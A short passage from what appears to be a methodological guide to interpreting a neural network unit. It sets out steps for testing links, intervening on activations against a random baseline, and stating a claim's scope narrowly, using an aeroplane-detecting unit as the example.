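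3. **Test several links.** Each test should vary something that the others hold fixed, such as the aeroplane's shape, its surroundings or the question. Include links that should be absent, for example to the colour of the sky.
4. **Intervene.** Replace the unit's activation, and any others that normally change with it, with values from another photograph. Predict the new answer, and compare the effect with that of a random change of equal size.
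5. **State the scope.** Say which feature, network and tasks the result covers. "Unit 150 responds to flying wings in daylight photographs" is a claim that such a test can support, while "neural networks understand aeroplanes" is not.
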